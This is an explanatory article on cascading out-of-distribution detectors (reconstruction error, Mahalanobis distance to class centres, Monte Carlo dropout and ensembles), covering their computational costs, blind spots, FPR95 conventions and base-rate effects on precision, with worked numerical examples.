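# Cascades of out-of-distribution detectors: screening inputs with cheap tests before expensive ones

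## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how a cascade joins them

An out-of-distribution detector is a test that runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. A cascade runs several detectors in sequence, usually starting with the one that needs the least computation, so that many inputs leave before reaching the detectors that need more. Engineers like this arrangement because detectors differ widely in how much computation they need, and a deployed system may have to check every input it receives.

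An in-distribution (ID) input is of the kind the model was trained on, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source the training data did not cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car whose sign reader was trained on European traffic signs and then meets a Chinese one.

### Why a model is confident about things it has never seen

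In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it images of random noise. The network still gave its top prediction an average probability of 91%.

The last step of the network accounts for much of this. A classifier computes a raw score for each of the ten classes, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total. The exponential grows so fast that a modest lead in raw score becomes near-certainty. If nine digits have a raw score of 0 and the tenth has 3, the tenth gets 69%. With a raw score of 5 it gets 94%, and with 8 it gets 99.7%. The ten probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the network cannot output "none of these". RBC Borealis'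 tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* calls this design choice by its standard name, the closed-world assumption, which means the builders expect only the classes seen in training to turn up.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the raw scores are linear functions of the input. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the leading class's lead over the others grows at a constant rate, and softmax pushes its probability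 towards 100%. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which is a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect of scaling by experiment. For their digit classifier, multiplying noise images by a median factor of 1.5 was enough to reach 99.9% confidence. When they clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence. A special training scheme reduced that share to zero for the digit classifier, but only to 50% for a classifier of house numbers.

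The 91% figure depends on the classifier and the inputs. The digit classifier of Hein and colleagues averaged only 46% confidence on unscaled, smoothed noise, but 82% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 80% on pictures of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images. Confidence tends to drop on unfamiliar inputs, but much too little for anyone to trust the reported figure.

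### A score, a threshold and a decision

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector consists of a score S(x), which is a number for each input x, and a threshold λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, classifies x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and as in-distribution (ID) otherwise. The simplest score is the negative of the classifier's top probability. Others measure how badly a second network reproduces the input, how far the input lies from clusters of training data, or how much repeated predictions disagree.

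From here on, a higher score means a more unusual input. Some papers use the opposite scale. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, accept an image when its score is above the threshold. Changing the sign of the score converts one scale to the other.

Engineers usually set the threshold with a calibration set, a batch of ID inputs held out from training. They score the batch and pick, for example, the value that 95% of the scores fall below. This determines what share of normal inputs the detector will flag, as long as the normal inputs stay the same, but not what share of unusual inputs it will miss. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) explains that thresholds are set on ID data because it is usually plentiful, while the OOD inputs a system will meet are hard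 to collect in advance.

The system can make two kinds of error. A false flag is an ID input that the system calls OOD, and a miss is an OOD input that it lets through as normal. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that the system flags, so the detection rate and the miss rate add up to 100%. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but also causes more false flags.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for the noise images despite their 91% confidence, because real digits tended to get even higher confidence. For letters in printed typefaces, the AUROC was 0.85.

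The result depends heavily on which OOD inputs the tester picks. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other kinds of objects as near OOD, and images of digits, textures and scenery as far OOD.

The border between ID and OOD depends partly on the detector's purpose. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because the classifier should still recognise the dog. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical imaging benchmarks, argue that detectors should also be tested on detecting such shifts, for example in scans from a different machine. A hospital may want those scans flagged in one application but consider the flag a mistake in another.

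### What "false positive" means

Papers on OOD detection also rely on FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It is easy to misread because researchers disagree about which class is positive.

Liang and colleagues count ID images as positive, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts. Their FPR95 is therefore a miss rate, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. On one pair of datasets, their method cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3% while the rate of false flags stayed at 5%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count OOD examples as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs falsely flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies.

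The two numbers can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Accepting 95% of ID inputs puts the threshold at about 1.64, and 25% of OOD inputs fall below it. Catching 95% of OOD inputs puts the threshold at about −0.29, and 61% of ID inputs lie above it. A paper using the first threshold would report an FPR95 of 25%, and a paper using the second would report 61%. The AUROC is 0.91 in both cases because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

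Readers also can't tell from a benchmark's name which class counts as positive. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, count ID as positive, but Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive in version 1.5 of the same benchmark. Gutbrod and colleagues also declare OOD the positive class, but then define FPR95 as the false positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of ID data correctly. Taken literally, that rate would always be 5%, so the useful reading is again the miss rate. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* cites false positive rates of 60% to 96% in OpenOOD. These rates mean that most OOD inputs pass without an alarm, though someone new to the field might take them to mean that false alarms are frequent. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still counts ID as positive.

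From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Despite its name, it is a miss rate, so lower is better. *Cascade Watchdog* (Amigo, Bui and colleagues, 2021), which describes a two-stage cascade, uses the opposite convention. It counts outliers as positive, so its false positives are ID inputs flagged as outliers and its false negatives are missed outliers.

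### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ID inputs by mistake. That looks respectable. Now let 10,000 inputs arrive, of which 1% are OOD:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 590 flags, 95 are right, or about one in six. The detector has not become any worse. There are simply 99 normal inputs for every unusual one, and a small share of a large group outnumbers nearly all of a small group. In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, D is the detection rate and F is the share of ID inputs flagged, then the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

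πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

For half of its flags to be correct at a 1% OOD rate, this detector would have to wrongly flag just under 1% of ID inputs instead of 5%. Overall accuracy would not be a useful measure here, because a system that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

Test sets usually hide the effect because they contain so many OOD examples. Hendrycks and colleagues used one for every five ID examples, and at that ratio about four out of five of the same detector's flags would be correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a case where such a figure did not carry over to new data. One detector had an average precision of 0.955 on two pools of data where its target was common. On a third pool, where the target made up 10.5%, its precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 predicted by the formula.

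Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same pattern in detectors that check whether an attacker has taken over an AI agent. With 2% of sessions under attack, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When they changed the mix of harmless sessions, some of which look more suspicious than others, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. So F, too, varies with the normal inputs a detector receives.

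Combining detectors does not always improve results, so anyone who joins several has to check how the false positive rate changes. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images were synthetic, 13% of the ensemble's alerts would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

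### How a cascade joins detectors

Each stage of a cascade is a detector with one or more thresholds. A stage either decides about an input, in which case no later stage runs on it, or passes it to the next stage. A stage's pass-on rate is the share of the inputs it receives that it passes on. The last stage must decide about every input that reaches it.

Cascades differ in which decisions the earlier stages may take, and there are three main rules.

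Under early flagging, a stage can end the process only by flagging an input as OOD. The system therefore accepts an input only if it passes every stage, as in the cascade of Amigo and colleagues.

Under early clearing, a stage can end the process only by marking an input as normal, so the system flags an input only if every stage marks it as suspicious.

A stage with a two-sided exit has two thresholds. It clears inputs that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and passes the rest to the next stage. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, call the range between the thresholds a window and place it around the score at which the stage, deciding alone, would switch from clearing inputs to flagging them.

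The following example uses invented figures to compare these rules. A system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD and 9,900 are ID, the same mix as in the table above. It has three stages. The first measures reconstruction error and uses 1 unit of computation per input, the second measures distance to cluster centres and uses 2, and the third estimates uncertainty by repeated sampling and uses 30. Running all three on every input takes 33 units per input, or 330,000 in total, of which the third stage uses 300,000.

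## Three detectors of rising cost: reconstruction error, distance to cluster centres and repeated sampling

The figures of 1, 2 and 30 units are only an illustration, but their order reflects how much network computation each detector needs. Reconstruction error takes one run of a small extra network, distance to cluster centres takes one run of the classifier and a little arithmetic, and repeated sampling takes many runs of the classifier. Each detector also has blind spots, meaning kinds of OOD input that tend to get low scores. The designer of a cascade needs to know these as well as how much computation each detector needs.

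### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Its first half, the encoder, turns the n numbers of the input (such as the pixel values of an image) into a much shorter list, the bottleneck. Its second half, the decoder, turns that list back into n numbers. Engineers train both halves together on ID inputs, without labels, so that the output matches the input as closely as possible. The bottleneck is too small to hold an exact copy, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training data, such as the way pen strokes run in handwritten digits. It should therefore do a poor job of reconstructing an input that lacks these regularities.

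The score is usually the mean squared error. If xⱼ is the j-th number of the input and x̂ⱼ is its rebuilt version, then

S(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Suppose every normal input is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 10, such as (2, 2) or (7, 7). One number is enough to describe such a pair, so an autoencoder with a bottleneck of one can store the average and output it twice. It rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly. It turns the unusual pair (1, 3) into (2, 2), which gives a score of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch it. But it also rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly, although that pair lies far outside the training data.

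Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, described early on how reconstruction error can miss OOD inputs. A decoder can only output images on a certain surface within the space of all possible images. Training fits that surface to the ID data, but the surface also extends to places where no training data lie. An OOD input close to one of those places gets a low reconstruction error.

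To test the idea, they trained a separate autoencoder on each handwritten digit and treated the other nine digits as OOD. The autoencoder for the digit 1 had an FPR95 of 0.4%, so it missed almost no OOD digits. The one for the digit 8 had an FPR95 of 99.8%, perhaps because a network that can reconstruct an 8 can also reconstruct most of the loops and curves in other digits. Even the autoencoder for zeros, which did well overall, reconstructed some other digits better than it reconstructed 48% of zeros, so a threshold low enough to catch those digits would falsely flag about half of all zeros.

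A wider bottleneck does not solve this. For the digit 2, the FPR95 rose from 47% with a bottleneck of four numbers to 100% with sixteen. As the bottleneck approaches the size of the input, the network can learn to copy whatever it receives.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that the simplest autoencoders, those without non-linear units, can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from their training data. Such an autoencoder learns a flat surface, the same one that principal component analysis finds. The surface extends forever, and every point on it has a reconstruction error of zero. Networks of ReLU units can behave in much the same way, because they can become linear beyond the edge of the training data. Hein and colleagues' proof about overconfident classifiers relies on the same property.

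Bouman and Heskes also looked for such points in an autoencoder trained on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of bottleneck values into images and fed each image back into the autoencoder. One image resembled no particular digit but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a real digit was 8.47. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an error above 1 must be a sum over pixels, not an average.) In a network trained on the digits 0 and 1, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, while real digits had errors of at least 1.61.

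These images came from a deliberate search, so they show that blind spots exist but not how often ordinary OOD inputs fall into them. The blind spots are hard to predict. Whether they appeared depended on the choice of digits and the network's random starting values, and some vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. An engineer who has only ID data can't tell from the training results whether an autoencoder has the problem. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such inputs before relying on the detector.

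Very simple inputs cause trouble for a different reason. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives the example of an all-black image, whose pixels are all zero. An autoencoder with no bias terms (constants added at each layer) outputs all zeros for this image, so the reconstruction is perfect. More generally, Zhou shows that the error can't exceed a constant plus a multiple of the input's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). So inputs with small values tend to have small errors whether or not they are normal.

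Zhou argues that reconstruction error is a valid measure of unusualness under two conditions. The decoder must rebuild ID inputs well, and the encoder must map the new input to a part of the bottleneck space that ID inputs also occupy. When both hold, the decoder's output resembles ID data, so an OOD input will differ from it. The conditions conflict, because a tight bottleneck leaves fewer empty regions for OOD inputs to land in but also makes ordinary photographs harder to rebuild.

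Zhou's solution is to rebuild the classifier's internal features instead of the image, since the features leave out most of the irrelevant detail. At first this raised the FPR95 from 42.0% to 99.5%, with CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as the ID data and cropped pictures from another collection as the OOD data. The classifier tended to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images, and smaller features have smaller errors. Dividing the error by the overall size of the features brought the FPR95 down to 5.9%, and further changes brought it to 1.5%. With a second type of classifier, the full method's FPR95 was higher, at 14.8%. The method also works best on classifiers trained without weight decay, a common training technique, but leaving it out cut the second classifier's accuracy from 77% to 72%.

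Reconstruction error detects clutter such as random noise well. Noise has no regularities, so a small bottleneck cannot hold it and the reconstruction must be poor. Computing the error takes one pass through the encoder and decoder. Denouden and colleagues' encoder had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 2 filters, before the bottleneck, and the decoder mirrored it. Larger and more varied images need a larger network. Sjögren and Trygg (2021) add in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* that a separate detector may not respond to the same variation that makes the classifier fail. For example, an autoencoder for street scenes might give a high score to an unusual pattern of leaves that has no effect on the classifier.

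### Distance to cluster centres

The classifier's own features can also be used to measure how unusual an input is. A typical image classifier reduces an image to a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers just before it computes the class scores. Training tends to give images of the same class similar lists, so if we treat each list as a point in space, the classes form clusters. An input whose point lies far from every cluster is suspicious.

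Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a detector that works on an already trained classifier. They run the training data through the network and average the features of each class c to get its centre μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around its class centre and how the features vary together. All classes share one matrix. For a new input with features z, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

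S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Leaving out Σ⁻¹ gives the squared Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, squared. Lee and colleagues use the opposite sign.

The two distances can rank points differently. For example, a single cluster centred at (0, 0) might have two features that vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 3 and the second with 0.5, so that the cluster is a long, flat ellipse. Point A is at (4, 0) and point B is at (0, 2).

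| | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 0) | 4 | 4²/3² ≈ 1.8 |
| B = (0, 2) | 2 | 2²/0.5² = 16 |

A is twice as far from the centre as B by Euclidean distance, but normal points vary a lot in A's direction and hardly at all in B's. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, 41% of normal points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, and only about one in 3,000 has a larger one than B. A Euclidean distance threshold that accepts 95% of normal points would be about 5.9, which accepts both A and B. The equivalent threshold for squared Mahalanobis distance would be about 6.0, which accepts A and flags B.

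*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes the same effect for any number of features. A deviation gets more weight in directions with less variance. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 image classifier, with a set of other photographs as OOD, Mahalanobis distance detected OOD inputs better than Euclidean distance.

The distance test adds very little computation if the classifier runs anyway. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, needs roughly four billion multiplications per image and produces 2,048 features. If an engineer rescales the features and the centres by the covariance, the ordinary Euclidean distance between them equals the Mahalanobis distance. Rescaling a new input's features takes 2,048², or about 4.2 million, multiplications, and comparing them with 1,000 class centres takes another 2 million, which together add about 0.15% to the classifier's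 computation. Comparing the features with every training image instead would take 2.6 billion multiplications for a training set of 1.28 million, more than half as many as the classifier itself needs. *ReMaD* (2026) avoids such nearest-neighbour methods for this reason.

Some published results for this detector come from versions that need more computation. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's top probability. Their full method detected 96.4%. It combines distances from many layers and slightly alters each image to bring it closer to the nearest centre, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. Altering the image requires a gradient calculation and another run of the network.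 A cascade that uses only the plain distance to save computation will therefore probably have a detection rate closer to 54.5% than to 96.4% on such data.

Class labels make the centres easier to find but aren't essential. An engineer can group the training features with k-means, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, link each image to its most similar neighbours and look for densely connected groups. They found 13 groups in CIFAR-10 and 109 in CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. However, they chose the number of neighbours that brought the group count closest to the number of classes, which someone with unlabelled data would not know.

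The distance test mainly misses OOD inputs whose features land inside a cluster. This can happen because a classifier learns only the features that help it tell the training classes apart. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that without constraints on the network, ID and OOD inputs can end up in the same place in feature space. Researchers call this feature collapse, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) states that it makes OOD detection from high-level features impossible.

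For example, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

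Li and colleagues then asked how much of this error a better distance could remove. For classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a simple linear test on the features of both ID and OOD images. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would not have the OOD images in advance. Even this test did not fully separate the most difficult OOD images from the ID ones. With the largest model they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, the test's AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect 1. They call this gap irreducible, but the linear test is a stand-in for the best possible test, and a more flexible one might do better.

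Another part of the error came from features that carry no information about the OOD inputs and only add noise to the distance. Keeping only the useful directions raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped with one OOD dataset hurt with others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD inputs to expect.

Changing how the classifier is built and trained can limit feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) constrains the network so that the distance between two inputs' features stays within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs, which prevents different inputs from having identical features. Unlike Lee and colleagues' detector, this method can't be added to a classifier that has already been trained.

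Nearly blank images are a problem for this detector too. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined why it works well with some ImageNet classifiers and badly with others. On one set of OOD images, its FPR95 was 31.3% with one classifier and 58.2% with another, although the second classified images more accurately. In the second classifier, the length of the feature vector varied far more than the detector assumes, and long vectors got high scores whether the image was ID or OOD. A black or single-colour image produces weak responses throughout such a network, so its vector is short and its score is low. Dividing each vector by its length before measuring the distance improved results consistently across 44 models.

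A blank image can therefore get past both a plain autoencoder and a plain Mahalanobis detector for related reasons, and running one after the other would not help. Sjögren and Trygg found that distance to class centres, measured in a classifier of clothing images, also failed completely on random noise. It did very well on pictures of shoes, which they had left out of the training data. Other distance scores were also better at detecting the shoes than handwritten digits, even though shoes look much more like other clothing to a person. How near or far an OOD input seems to a person is thus a poor guide to where its features will lie.

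### Repeated sampling

Sampling-based detectors run an input through several slightly different versions of a model and check whether the predictions agree. The versions should give similar answers in regions with plenty of training data, but may differ elsewhere because the data do not determine the answer there.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, show how to get many versions of a network from a single trained one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, which keeps the network from depending too much on any of them. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, so each run uses a different random part of the network. They show that this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the models that fit the training data, weighting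 each by its probability.

1. Run the input through the network T times, switching off a new random selection of units each time. Run t gives a set of class probabilities p_t.
2. Average the T sets to get p̄.
3. Compute the entropy of the average, H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log₂ p̄_k, where k runs over the classes. Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely.
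4. Compute the entropy of each run separately and take the average.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 3. The difference measures how much the runs disagree, and its technical name is mutual information.

Take a classifier of cats and dogs with T = 4 and three inputs:

| Input | Probability of "cat" in the four runs | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the runs | Disagreement |
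|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The runs agree on A, which could be a clear photograph of a cat. They also agree on B, but each run is split between the two animals, as it would be for an ID photograph too blurred to make out. On C, each run is confident, but the runs contradict each other. The average prediction is the same for B and C, so the entropy of the average is too. Only the disagreement between runs distinguishes them.

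Researchers use both quantities as scores. Sjögren and Trygg, for example, used entropy with 30 runs. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that entropy can be high either because an input is ambiguous or because it is unlike the training data. To show this, they trained a classifier on MNIST with ambiguous digits added. The entropy of a single run could not separate the ambiguous digits, which are ID, from pictures of clothing.

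Disagreement is not always the better score in practice. In their tests with five networks trained on CIFAR-10, entropy had a slightly higher AUROC than disagreement for house numbers (0.977 against 0.972) but a slightly lower one for another set of photographs (0.901 against 0.909). Standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so they rarely show entropy's weakness. Disagreement is more useful in a system that receives many blurred or borderline inputs.

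Those five networks formed a deep ensemble, the other common way of getting several versions of a model. Engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting values and average the predictions. The calculation in steps 2 to 5 stays the same. Ensembles need no dropout, but engineers must train and store every network. If a model predicts quantities rather than classes, disagreement can be the average squared distance of the individual predictions from their mean, as in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error. Another variant compares the network's inner features across dropout runs. *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can fail if one picks the wrong distance measure.

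Repeated sampling from a language model requires neither dropout nor an ensemble, because the model normally samples each word from its predicted probabilities and so can give different answers to the same question. The detector runs the question through the model T times, groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. With ten answers, the entropy is 0.47 bits if nine agree and 1.57 bits if they split into groups of four, three and three. All the answers come from one unchanged model, so a wide spread may only mean that the question has many good answers. For example, a request for a cat's name will score high even if such requests are familiar.

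For all these methods, computation grows in proportion to the number of runs. Thirty runs of Monte Carlo dropout take about thirty times the computation of one prediction, and an ensemble of five takes about five times as much. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation. If only the last layers use dropout, an engineer can run the earlier layers once and repeat just the rest, which may take much less computation. Using fewer runs also saves computation but increases the random error in the average. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so a quarter as many runs doubles it.

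Repeated sampling misses an OOD input when all versions make the same confident mistake. In the table, input A could be a fox that every run classifies as a cat, and the calculation would not reveal it. Sjögren and Trygg's clothing classifier made a similar mistake on noise in which every pixel takes one of two extreme values. Monte Carlo dropout failed to detect this noise even with 30 runs.

Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty methods measure doubt about which of the known classes is right, while an OOD detector should measure doubt about whether the input belongs to any of them. As training data increases, they argue, the models that fit it become more alike and disagree less, even though OOD inputs can still occur. In their test with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training data increased. But only the last layer varied in that experiment, while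 the features were fixed. Separately trained networks can agree on every ID input and still differ on other inputs, so the argument is weaker against deep ensembles than against the method they tested.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier's prediction is rightly uncertain, and a detector that relies on this uncertainty can wrongly flag them as OOD. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with OOD images, scores based on the uncertainty of a single run had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Measuring disagreement between repeated runs should in principle reduce these false flags, since every run may give high probability to the same two labels.

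### Which detector is cheapest depends on what already runs

| Detector | Computation per input | Data needed | Typical catch | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | One run of an extra network, often a small one | ID inputs without labels | Noise and other detail that the network can't compress | Blank or very simple inputs, and inputs near the surface of images the decoder can output |
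| Distance to the nearest centre | Almost nothing beyond one run of the classifier | ID inputs with labels, or a clustering step | Inputs with features unlike those of any class | OOD inputs with features inside a cluster, and short feature lists if no one has normalised them |
| Monte Carlo dropout | T runs of the classifier | Labelled ID inputs and a classifier trained with dropout | Inputs on which the runs contradict each other | Inputs that all runs confidently misclassify |
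| Deep ensemble | One run of each network | Labelled ID inputs and several rounds of training | Inputs on which the networks contradict each other | Inputs that all networks confidently misclassify |
| Repeated answers from a language model | T generated answers and a comparison of their meanings | Normal questions for setting the threshold | Questions with a different answer each time | The same wrong answer every time |

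Suppose computing reconstruction error with the autoencoder takes 1 unit of compute and one run of the classifier takes 2. Measuring distance to cluster centres then takes 2 units, nearly all of it for running the classifier, and repeated sampling with 15 runs takes 30. This order suits a cascade that screens inputs before the classifier has run.

In many systems, though, the classifier runs on every input anyway, because producing a prediction is the system's purpose, so the distance test doesn't add the classifier's 2 units of computation. Going by the ResNet-50 figures, the distance calculation adds about 0.003 units, while the autoencoder still adds 1. The distance test then adds by far the least computation, and it should come first if computation alone decides the order.

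Reconstruction error can also take little extra computation if the detector reuses features the classifier has already computed. Zhou reconstructs these features with small networks. Sjögren and Trygg measure how far the features lie from a flat surface fitted to those of the training data, which amounts to the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder. Repeated sampling can reuse little of the classifier's ordinary run, because that run has dropout switched off. It needs T additional full runs unless the early layers have no dropout and their outputs can be reused.

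## The case for flagging obvious outliers early

Early flagging lets a cascade stop early only when a test judges the input to be out-of-distribution (OOD). People who favour it begin their case with inputs that can be judged without a deep network, such as a frame from a camera with a broken sensor or an image of pure noise.

### Why far outliers should leave first

Running a classifier on a broken frame wastes computation and produces a prediction that someone may believe. *Halt the Hallucination* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) calls the second problem semantic hallucination, because the network assigns meaning to a signal that has none. In its tests, using the top probability of a CIFAR-100 classifier as an OOD score gave an FPR95 of 88% on MNIST digits. *SkipOOD* (Haque, Raman et al., 2024) adds that an early flag warns the operator sooner and exposes less of a large model to attack.

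Early flagging also lets different detectors handle far and near OOD inputs, since a detector that is good at finding far ones may be bad at finding near ones. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) explains this with classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays. In this form of feature collapse, training discards the features that distinguish X-rays from other pictures because they don't help to tell one disease from another. The classifier can then miss OOD images that any person would spot. One set of classifiers trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% for MNIST digits.

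Yang and colleagues also prove an extreme version of the claim. If the features that identify the kind of image are statistically independent of those that identify the class, and training compresses the input as far as the task allows, then the network's internal features contain no information about the kind of image. Real networks compress less than that. The average miss rates on their single-domain datasets show a partial loss:

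| Features used by the detector | FPR95, other kinds of image | FPR95, new classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained classifier, then fine-tuned on the ID data | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Pretrained network without fine-tuning | 0.9% | 79.7% |

Neither detector does well in both columns, so Yang and colleagues run one after the other. The first stage measures how far an image lies from its nearest training images in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and flags anything beyond the distance that covers 99% of the training data. A detector built on the specialised classifier then judges the rest. The first stage requires an extra network, so the reason to use it is better detection rather than less computation.

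### Cascade watchdog and its generated near-outliers

Amigo and colleagues applied the same division of labour to MNIST digits. Their first stage is an autoencoder that flags an image if its reconstruction error, here the square root of the summed squared pixel errors, exceeds 5. The second stage is a classifier with two classes, digits and near-outliers. Since they had no collection of near-outliers, they generated one:

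1. Train the autoencoder on digits.
2. Train a generator, a network that turns each training digit x into a new image y. Its training penalises any departure from a target distance T, both between x and y and between y and the autoencoder's reconstruction of y. Tying each y to a different x keeps the generated images varied, while the distance to the reconstruction keeps them close to the autoencoder's threshold. Overshooting T costs twice as much as falling short of it.
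3. Train the two-class classifier on the original digits and the generated images.

The best results came from generated images with an average error of 4.14, a little below the threshold of 5. The classifier was therefore trained mostly on the kind of image that the autoencoder lets through.

For the test, they used 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs. The autoencoder flagged 9,347 of them and passed on 653. They then trained the generator and the classifier ten times and tried several thresholds for the second stage. The averages include these four settings:

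| Digits falsely flagged by the second stage | Share of the 653 pictures caught | Detection rate of both stages together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.03% | 56.4% | 97.2% |
| 0.75% | 69.9% | 98.0% |
| 3.0% | 77.0% | 98.5% |

Amigo and colleagues highlight the last setting and give its overall detection rate as 98.6%, but their figures come to 98.5%. The 77% also had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across training runs. The third setting may be the better choice, because going from 0.75% to 3.0% false flags catches about 46 more of the 10,000 clothing pictures but wrongly flags about 228 more out of every 10,000 digits.

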